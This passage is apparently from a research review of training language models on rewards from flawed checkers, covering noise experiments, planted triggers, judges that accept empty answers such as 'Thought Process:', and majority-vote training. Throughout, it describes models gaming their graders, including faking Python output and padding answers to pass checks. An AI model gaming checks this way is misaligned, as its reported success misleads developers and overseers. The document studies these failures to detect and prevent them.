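| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 |

The small losses are uncertain. At a 20% error rate, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, the average fell below the untrained model's score, but the four runs varied widely. The theory predicts no systematic movement at J = 0, but random changes to a network's parameters can still make it worse.

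Some of the improvement in these runs came from an error-free signal. Plesner and colleagues never altered the penalty for a missing code block, so the model could always learn to put its answer in one. In their additional runs with separate false positive and false negative rates, the peak score was 0.78 even with J = 0, so the peaks of 0.82 and 0.84 in the two runs with J = 0.1 give only limited support for very weak checkers. It is also impossible to tell from these runs which kind of error does more harm. Each error applied to the whole group, so either kind alone gave every program in the group the same test score, which did not distinguish better programs from worse ones.

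### Larger losses

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found much more damage. Their standard setting had 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, so J was 0.7. Training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with these noisy rewards harmed abilities it was not being trained on. Its score fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on a set of school science questions and from 60.7% to 50.0% on a broad test of knowledge. Training on correct rewards left both scores almost unchanged.

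They also made the checker's errors depend on the format of the answer. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was therefore 0.75 for low-risk formats and 0.35 for high-risk ones. A small Qwen model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks nevertheless fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. Because J was positive for both kinds of format, it gives no reason to expect a loss, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

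El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, reversed individual rewards at random. Gupta and Joshi reported losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points relative to training without errors, depending strongly on the model. That comparison does not by itself show whether any model ended below its starting point.

### Why the results differ

The studies changed several things at once, but a few differences probably account for much of the disagreement.

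The effect of random errors depends on whether they reverse whole groups of verdicts or individual ones. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses the direction of that group's update but leaves the outputs divided in the same way. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average update is 1 − 2f times the correct one. Reversing individual verdicts can also give different rewards to outputs that should get the same one. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. With no errors, or with the whole group reversed, they all get the same reward and the model does not change. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being reversed, 81% of such groups contain at least one rejected program, and training pushes the model away from correct work. These updates cancel on average, but they add a lot of random movement. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing 10% of individual test results or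 individual programs lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points in two models, compared with 0.5 to 0.9 points for whole groups. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment, while Qwen2.5-7B learned under heavier noise. The Llama model was also unstable in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, where its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 even when the checker made no errors. Noise may have exposed an existing weakness in the training, though the tasks and methods differed.

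Neither Rad and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues used a KL penalty, so even a weak push from the rewards could keep accumulating. With a penalty, training settles where the pull towards the starting model balances that push. A smaller J weakens the push, so the final model is worse. For one setting, Rad and colleagues' equation with a penalty predicts that a model starting at 50% correct would reach 93% with a perfect checker, but only about 62% with the J = 0.1 checker above.

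Most versions of this training use clipping, which stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved by a set amount, such as 20% or 28%, since the last batch of outputs. This limits the damage from a batch with bad verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without clipping, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

Plesner and colleagues trained their model on each problem roughly 33 times, with new random errors each time, so most of the errors could average out. Cai and colleagues made one pass over their problems, and Rad and colleagues made two.

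### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction replaces each reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

(R − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. On average, correct answers earn exactly 1 and wrong answers 0. But the correction divides by J, which is small for a weak checker, so the corrected rewards become very large and training becomes unstable.

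Cai and colleagues' "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It weights accepted answers by FNR and rejected ones by FNR − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. The weights then average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training discourages only the wrong answers. To estimate the FNR during training, they had a small language model recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers. El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate how often rewards are reversed, then remove the resulting bias.

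Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections worked well. Llama-3.2-3B's general abilities stayed close to those of the untrained model, and with format-dependent errors the small Qwen model reached 31.2% and 31.9% instead of 17.6%. But it is unclear whether removing bias caused the improvement. Each correction only stretches and shifts the rewards, and the usual comparison within a group would undo that completely. Cai and colleagues therefore had to bypass part of the usual procedure, and this change may account for some of the improvement.

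### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that if J is above zero, errors slow training but do not change where it ends. The experiments with whole groups and whole questions support this, since models trained with many errors came close to those trained with none. In Rad and colleagues' own experiment, accuracy was still rising for every positive J when training stopped after two passes, which they acknowledge is too few to show where the curves would end.

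For a developer with a fixed budget, the distinction matters less than it seems, because a model that needs 27 times as much training to reach 99% will usually end up less accurate. With a KL penalty, final accuracy depends on J even with unlimited training. Cai and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the theory, because their models scored lower on some tests after training than before, even though J was well above zero.

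The theory also requires the error rates to stay fixed while the model changes. If J varies, the equation still gives the direction at each moment, but a positive J at the start is little help in predicting the final result. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but 17% from a stronger one. If that checker accepted 80% of correct answers from both, J would fall from 0.48 to −0.03. The measurement compared different models rather than following one model through training, where the shift could be smaller or larger.

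J can also differ between questions. The same checker wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Because the equation applies to each question separately, a checker with a good average J could still train a model toward wrong answers on the hard questions.

In experiments with random errors, the researchers fix the error rates, so the rates can't change during training. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the random errors with the verdicts of a small language model, the rewards kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, still well above the untrained model's 0.487. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, training Llama-3.2-3B on rewards from a language model lowered its average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 12.6% to 8.7%, whereas training it with a rule-based checker raised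 the average to 15.9%. A model in training may be able to exploit the errors of a language model judge, which it can't do with random errors.

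## Experiments that add errors a model can learn to trigger

A model can't control random errors, but it can learn to trigger an error that occurs whenever an answer contains a certain word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to find out when they do harm.

The experiments used two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so it was possible to start with a correct checker and add one chosen error pattern at a time. The models trained on the altered checker's verdicts, while the correct checker scored the same answers separately. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new sums, with four answers to each.

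### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three kinds:

- Delay: the true score runs below that of training with a correct checker, but ends at about the same level.
- Plateau: the true score rises and then stops at a clearly lower level.
- Collapse: the true score eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

The table gives the share of 500 fresh sums that each model solved on a single attempt.

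| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
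| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Repeatable false negatives did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector, and both then learned the sums.

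The near-miss checker caused a plateau because, by about step 50, it accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. The models therefore earned almost no extra reward for getting an answer right instead of roughly right.

On a single attempt, only the collapsed models ended below their starting point. But a model that plateaued can also do worse than the untrained model if the untrained model gets many attempts. Given 16 attempts per sum, untrained OLMo solved 75.8% of the sums at least once, and the model trained on near misses solved 70.4%. Someone who could accurately pick the right answer out of 16 would have done better without the training.

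### A word and the way of answering that comes with it

A model could in principle add "python" to a correct solution as easily as "Certainly". With "Certainly", the models did roughly that, opening with the word and then working through the sum. With "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by a block of supposed output. They couldn't run the code, so the number in the block was arbitrary. For the sum above, one such answer gave −33.054, while the correct answer is 79.637.

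The earlier theory does not predict this. Both checkers accept every correct answer, so Youden's J and the covariance between passing and being correct cannot be negative. If training made all accepted answers more common by the same factor, the true score could only rise. For example, if 20% of answers are correct and another 5% are wrong but contain "python", removing all the others leaves a set that is 80% correct.

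In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call this idealised process a filter and show why real training departs from it. A network uses the same parameters for every question, so a reward on one question changes its answers to the others. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per question in every run. In some runs each question had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared one.

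Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. Training cut this to 2.5% when a different wrong answer was accepted for each question, because each was rejected on the other 63 questions, which made it less likely on all of them. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 questions, the share ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. At a higher learning rate, the shared wrong answer became far more common in all ten runs. The difference between shared and separate wrong answers disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every question its own copy of the network.

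The "python" checker is like the shared case, since it doesn't penalise the word on any sum. Models also need little training to switch to code by changing the first few words of an answer. Code then earns reward every time, while careful calculation initially earns it about one time in five. This probably explains why the models abandoned calculation even on sums they could have solved.

### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

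Egashira and colleagues propose two measurements, both taken before training, to tell harmful triggers from milder ones. The first is how often the trigger appears in the model's answers. The second is its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest:

C(t) = average of A* over all answers that contain trigger t

Here A* is the score an answer would get relative to its group if the training checker were correct. If two of four answers to an arithmetic problem are correct, the correct ones have an A* of +1 and the wrong ones have an A* of −1. A phrase that appears only in the two correct answers then has a conditional advantage of +1, and a phrase that appears in all four has a conditional advantage of 0.

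To test the idea, they collected 10,240 answers from untrained OLMo and listed three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
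| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of correct working, so they became more common as correct working did, until nearly every answer passed and learning stalled. "Let me verify" was fairly rare and tended to appear in worse answers. It became even rarer as the model learned to solve the sums, and the model did about as well as with a correct checker. "Reason step by" is part of the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering.

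Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in performance follows conditional advantage multiplied by frequency. This product is the covariance between the phrase and the true advantage, but the final scores do not change linearly with it. The product is about +0.011 for "add the first", −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", yet "let me verify" gives the best result. Advantage and frequency explain the results better as separate factors. The sign of the advantage separates plateau from collapse, and for phrases with a negative advantage, frequency indicates whether the habit takes hold. Both "rare" and "frequent" here fall between 5% and 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers outside that range.

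### Where error rates mislead

"Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, so the altered checker accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers at the start. The model still collapsed, whereas a checker that accepted 50% of wrong answers at random left the same model at 87.4%.

Egashira and colleagues also halved the near-miss range, so the checker accepted wrong answers only above the correct one, or only below it. This checker made fewer errors at the start than the symmetric one, but the true score ended lower, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range rewards a model for consistently overestimating or underestimating, while a symmetric range favours neither.

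The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true score fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, so changing how often the trigger works does not affect it. A simpler explanation is that writing code at this rate earns an average reward of 0.5, so a model that solves more than half of its sums earns more by calculating.

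The same error can also be harmless to one model and very damaging to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the "python" checker worked like a correct one for it. Accepting near misses only caused a plateau in the two base models, but it made this model's true score decline at nearly every tolerance. The model could already produce nearly correct answers, so the reward did little to improve it.

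### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A correct checking program still misgrades answers if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. They took an existing set of supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because those answers were correct. They then trained the same model on 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels.

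The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, but it slightly outperformed the untrained model on single attempts. This gain may have come from learning to present answers properly, since a reward for format alone did about as well or better. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels fell up to 6.1 points below the untrained one. Training on labels drawn at random did more harm, lowering scores by 6.7 to 27.8 points relative to the untrained model even on single attempts.

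The training reward was misleadingly high, averaging 149% more with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model already tended to make those mistakes. At a 50% error rate, the forward correction of Cai and colleagues did not consistently help, even when given the true error rate, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the question and these errors depended on it.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses with human errors. They had to correct 372 of 600 sampled examples, each of which pairs a question with a database query. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected sample than on the original.

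### Planted weaknesses in the scorer

Other experiments plant a weakness in the scoring program or judging model and leave the model in training to find it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained eight models on number puzzles this way. Two learned to exploit the weakness, and the other six improved at the real task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on example solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the weakness, and trained them again. In two of the six, exploitation peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts, and performance on the real task collapsed. This fits the role of initial frequency, since a few examples were enough to introduce a behaviour that training could then reinforce.

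Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judging model a preference for irrelevant features, such as self-praise. The model trained with this judge learned to exploit the preference in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's scores on both tasks, from 31.7 to 23.7 on instruction following and from 42.8 to 36.1 on health questions. Training without a planted bias raised them to 33.3 and 47.4. Two other biases reduced the gain on health questions but did not cause a net loss.

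The model generally took longer to exploit features that were correlated with worse answers. On instruction following, one such feature was self-praise, which the model began exploiting only at step 478. The phrase experiments by Egashira and colleagues ran for at most 300 steps, so a trigger like "let me verify" might not stay harmless in a longer run.

Because the researchers chose these errors, the experiments show that a collapse can happen, but not how often checkers in real use contain errors that would cause one. Most of the experiments also add only one error, and errors can interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejects English with the one that accepts "Certainly", OLMo collapsed, while Qwen was only delayed because its Chinese answers did not contain the word. A shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model reproduced the three main outcomes, but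 the wider evidence comes mostly from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

### Noticing the loss

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin work out when the reward rises while correctness falls. If the checker accepts a share p of answers and a share q of those are wrong, then p(1 − q) of all answers are correct. When p rises from 50% to 90% and q from 20% to 70%, the correct share falls from 40% to 27%. Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this from the training record alone. The answers and verdicts would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so an alarm based on them would go off just as often when nothing was wrong. A person reading the "python" answers would soon notice the invented output, but that check uses information from outside the record.

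A developer can also test the checker before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, a task with an exact true score. One flawed checker did not penalise irrelevant reasons, so the model padded its explanations with them. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Before training, this checker had given the worse of two test explanations the higher score 21% of the time, and its scores had been too high overall. Arunkumar and colleagues found that these two measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted the kind of outcome, but the size of the damage varied widely between set-ups. The test explanations included padded ones, so someone had to anticipate padding when designing the test.

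Using a correct checker occasionally during training also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, plateaus mostly turned into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The flawed checker accepted everything they wrote, so they learned only from the steps that used the correct one.

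## Training and testing with the real flaws of automatic checkers

The checkers that developers use in practice contain unintentional errors. Some have done little harm beyond inflating training scores, while others have caused models to write only an opening phrase.

### What audits find

Answer matchers, which compare a model's final answer with a key, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common matchers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on one difficult problem set they accepted only 78% of the correct answers. A matcher may, for example, fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Wrongful rejections were more common with stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

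A matcher's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 review of 58 studies cites an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found that one matcher wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was at least 10,000.

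Test suites mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for wrong fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. These figures measure how many tasks have a gap that a deliberate search can find, not how many ordinary submissions are wrong. The gaps are also hard to close, since 61.9% of the additional tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the correct fix.

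Judging models also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one of them accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Youden's J is well above zero for all three checkers, at about 0.50, 0.90 and 0.59, so training on any of them should help if the errors are random.

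### Two test suites for the same problems

These audits examined fixed sets of outputs, so they could not show what happens when a model trains on the flawed verdicts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project, MBPP+, had already generated about 105 further tests per problem. Zhang trained small language models on 250 of the problems, rewarding some models for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, the problems and the amount of training.

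Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, five times with each set of tests. Each run lasted 400 steps and used no KL penalty. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

The original tests gave the Qwen model 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests did. On 292 new problems, all scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points behind the model trained on the extra tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from a lead of 0.42 points to a deficit of 0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would still count as minor.

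Both versions of the model scored about 2 points higher on average than the untrained one, so the flawed tests were better than no signal. The flawed tests may still have been noticeably worse than the larger test set, because a deficit of 0.74 points would be about a third of the total gain.

### Selecting old mistakes or learning new ones

In the main experiment, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all of them under written rules and confirmed real bugs in 1,342, or about 48% (confidence interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others were acceptable programs that the extra tests rejected, for example by using inputs that the problem did not allow, so even a test set more than 30 times as large measured the true value imperfectly. The share of real bugs was 69% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang documented more faults in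 the extra tests. The final share was 45% for the DeepSeek model and 63% for the Llama model, whose programs Zhang had checked least thoroughly.

Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. Several results support this:

- The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of the Qwen model's training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.
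- A cheap check before training predicted where the false positives would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. On the problems that this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.
- The untrained models already made the same mistakes. In 9 of 11 persistent cases, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among those of the trained models.
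- The models did not settle on one successful trick. In the largest persistent case, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different.

The training method partly explains this. If a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same reward, so training does not favour either. But in about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training pushed the model towards wrong code. Zhang found no sign that this effect accumulated over 400 steps.

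A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models and again found no growth. The evidence for Llama is weaker, since the analysis would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. All of these models are very small, the programs are short, and the follow-up used the same 250 problems. Zhang cites research in which exploitation becomes more common as tasks get longer, so the result may not carry over to agents working on large software projects.

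The average could also hide some damage. On new problems with weak original tests, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 1.60 points lower than the one trained on the extra tests. However, five problems accounted for 60% of this difference, and the DeepSeek model trained on the original tests scored 1.39 points higher than its counterpart.

Zhang also examined whether stronger models could catch such errors by reading the code without running it. Given a correct program and a wrong one that had passed the original tests, GPT-5.6 scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. When the wrong programs that had passed the tests were DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own, its rate was only 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The model may favour its own work, or a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. A further test in which two models judged each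 other's programs could not settle the question. Either way, a reviewer that reliably catches a small model's errors may miss many of those that a stronger model makes.

### Judging models that approve empty answers

Judging models have caused much more serious failures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and most of the others were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

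A model that answers no questions is worse than almost any starting model, so the training did net harm. A small KL penalty did not prevent this. This was a single run, so it does not show how often such failures happen.

The judge was 94.3% accurate on a benchmark of human-checked verdicts, so by ordinary standards it was not a weak signal. But when Zhao and colleagues tested it on five sets of questions with ten responses that had no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", it accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. Acceptance rates for other judges were 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The benchmark measured accuracy on ordinary answers, which were unlike the ones training produced.

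The researchers retrained two smaller judges on 20,000 additional examples of meaningless opening sentences, all labelled as wrong. These judges accepted almost none of the ten responses and remained accurate on ordinary answers. The researchers did not test whether a model in training could exploit the retrained judges.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, did run such a test. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, on 500 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and repeated the training ten times. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. On problems from MATH, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, and on GSM8K, 3 of 10 did. Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty. When they first trained the judge to reject a collection of misleading strings, none of the 20 runs collapsed.

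The threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of the outputs, so a collapsed run does not necessarily mean a ruined model. On MATH, the judge accepted an average of 655 wrong answers per run, but the number varied widely. Average accuracy was 15.4% with the original judge and 19.0% with the retrained one, by a rough measure that looks for the reference answer in the output. Training with the original judge therefore appears to work less well than training with a better one, but without the untrained model's accuracy, these figures cannot establish whether it left the model worse than before.

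The same paper reports two smaller experiments. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters exploited the original judge less, with 96 to 191 accepted errors in each of three runs, probably because it could get more reward from correct solutions. In the second, Li and colleagues replaced the judge with a specialised one called general-verifier, and all five runs collapsed. This judge had accepted fewer than 4% of the misleading strings in their earlier tests, but those tests had not included unfinished solutions with no answer. During training, it made up answers for these and approved them.

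### Rules and judges in the same training

Huang and colleagues compared rules and judging models more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using an answer matcher, either alone or with a judging model that rechecked any answer the matcher rejected. The judging model could accept correct answers that the matcher had missed, but it could also accept wrong ones. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

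| Checker | Average score |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0 |
| Matcher alone | 55.0 |
| Matcher and a general-purpose judge | 57.3 |
| Matcher and a judge fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 |

The matcher's false negatives reduced the gain from training by about 2.3 points, out of a possible 16.3, but training with the matcher was still far better than no training. Adding the general-purpose judge recovered those points. On science questions, where the matcher marked only 47% of correct answers as correct, the judge added 3.6 points.

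The fine-tuned judge started as a copy of the general-purpose one and was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model in training still learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that after about 450 steps, the judge's rewards no longer matched those of GPT-4o, the reference judge. The run's best result was still slightly better than with the matcher alone, so a developer who noticed the problem and returned to an earlier version of the model would have lost little compared with using rules.

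In a further run, a judge trained to give its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did not lead to exploitation. But skipping the reasoning does not by itself prevent exploitation, since the judge that accepted empty answers in Li and colleagues' experiment also replied with a single word.

Rules are not always the better choice, even when exploitation is a concern. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares rule-based checkers with judging models on answers such as complex formulas, and concludes that a strong judging model becomes much more important as the answers get harder to verify.

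### Which flaws a model finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first from a measure that they call exposure:

exposure = share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The expected number of false rewards per step at the start of training is the number of responses per step, times the fraction that contain the exploit, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. If a model writes 256 responses per step and 2% of them are a lone bracket, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, the model gets about 3.1 false rewards. A stock phrase that makes up 1% of responses and passes 90% of the time produces about 2.3. The bracket should therefore take over first, even though the judge is more likely to accept the phrase.

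The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with seven judges and 14 patterns, such as empty symbols and opening phrases. The model produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and in three control runs it did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on examples that contained the patterns before the main runs.

The model then exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first, whereas the pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, compared with 76% for easy ones.

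The difference between hard and easy problems comes from the way training compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

When the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer when it accepts six. On a hard problem, a meaningless response may be the only one that earns a reward, and training then reinforces it strongly.

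Lyu and colleagues also retested the two judges from Huang and colleagues' experiment. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the general-purpose judge did so on 13%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs, but the general-purpose judge in only one. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers, however. A third judge, xVerify, accepted almost none of the patterns, and no model exploited it.

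These findings help explain why the weak MBPP tests did so little damage, although no one has compared the two kinds of flaw in a single experiment. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually useless for the other 249, but a phrase such as "Thought Process:" can earn a reward on almost every question, so each success reinforces the same habit. Zhang's models could also earn plenty of reward without exploiting the weak tests, since between a third and a half of their programs passed even the extra tests.

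The difference between test suites and judging models is therefore not the important one. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose rule-based checker examined only the labels a model predicted for a set of examples. Models were supposed to find a general rule that produced these labels, but some learned to list the labels one by one. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker never misread a label, but the same shortcut worked on many tasks.

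The exposure measure predicts which pattern spreads first, but other patterns sometimes replaced that one later in training. The measure also requires a list of suspicious patterns, and testing only meaningless phrases would not have revealed that general-verifier completes unfinished solutions. Because the researchers had to teach their model the patterns, their experiment does not show how often an ordinary model would discover one.

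### Cheating beyond the training task

The damage from an exploited checker may extend beyond the task. Zhang cites evidence from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that a model that learns to cheat in training can later behave badly in unrelated situations. A developer who measured only coding ability would miss this damage. Zhang suggests that the MBPP errors are less likely to have this effect because the wrong programs look like honest attempts rather than cheating, but the MBPP experiment did not test this.

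Cheating rates also vary widely among advanced models. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark in which 13 such models used software tools on tasks graded by scripts. The share of attempts that exploited the grading ranged from 0% to 22.3% across models. Making the graders harder to exploit reduced the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the models' success at the real tasks. Cheating rates therefore depend on a benchmark's opportunities for cheating as well as on the model, and rates from different benchmarks are comparable only if those opportunities are similar.

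## Experiments with rewards that use no correct answers

Developers can train a model without correct answers by rewarding it for agreeing with itself or for being confident, and researchers have also tried random rewards. Some of these rewards raised scores on mathematics tests almost as much as rewards based on correct answers did, but longer training on agreement or confidence has ruined models.

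### Majority-vote training

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained language models on the questions of a test without using the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and takes the commonest result as correct.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 to answers that match this result and 0 to the others, using 32 of the 64 answers.
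4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the changed model votes again in the next round.

A model might answer one question correctly 60% of the time. On a second question, it might give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the remaining 25% spread over many other answers. A vote among 64 of the model's answers picks the right one about 95% of the time on the first question, even if all the wrong answers agree, but only about 8% of the time on the second.

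When the vote picks the right answer, it works as a perfect checker, with a Youden's J of 1. When it picks the popular wrong answer, it rejects every correct answer and accepts 45 of every 70 wrong ones, so J is −0.64.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse an idealised version of this training in which each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is 2 and the vote always picks the model's commonest answer, the two questions develop as follows:

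| | Start | After three rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% question: right | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| 30% question: right | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| 30% question: popular wrong answer | 45% | 87% | 100% |
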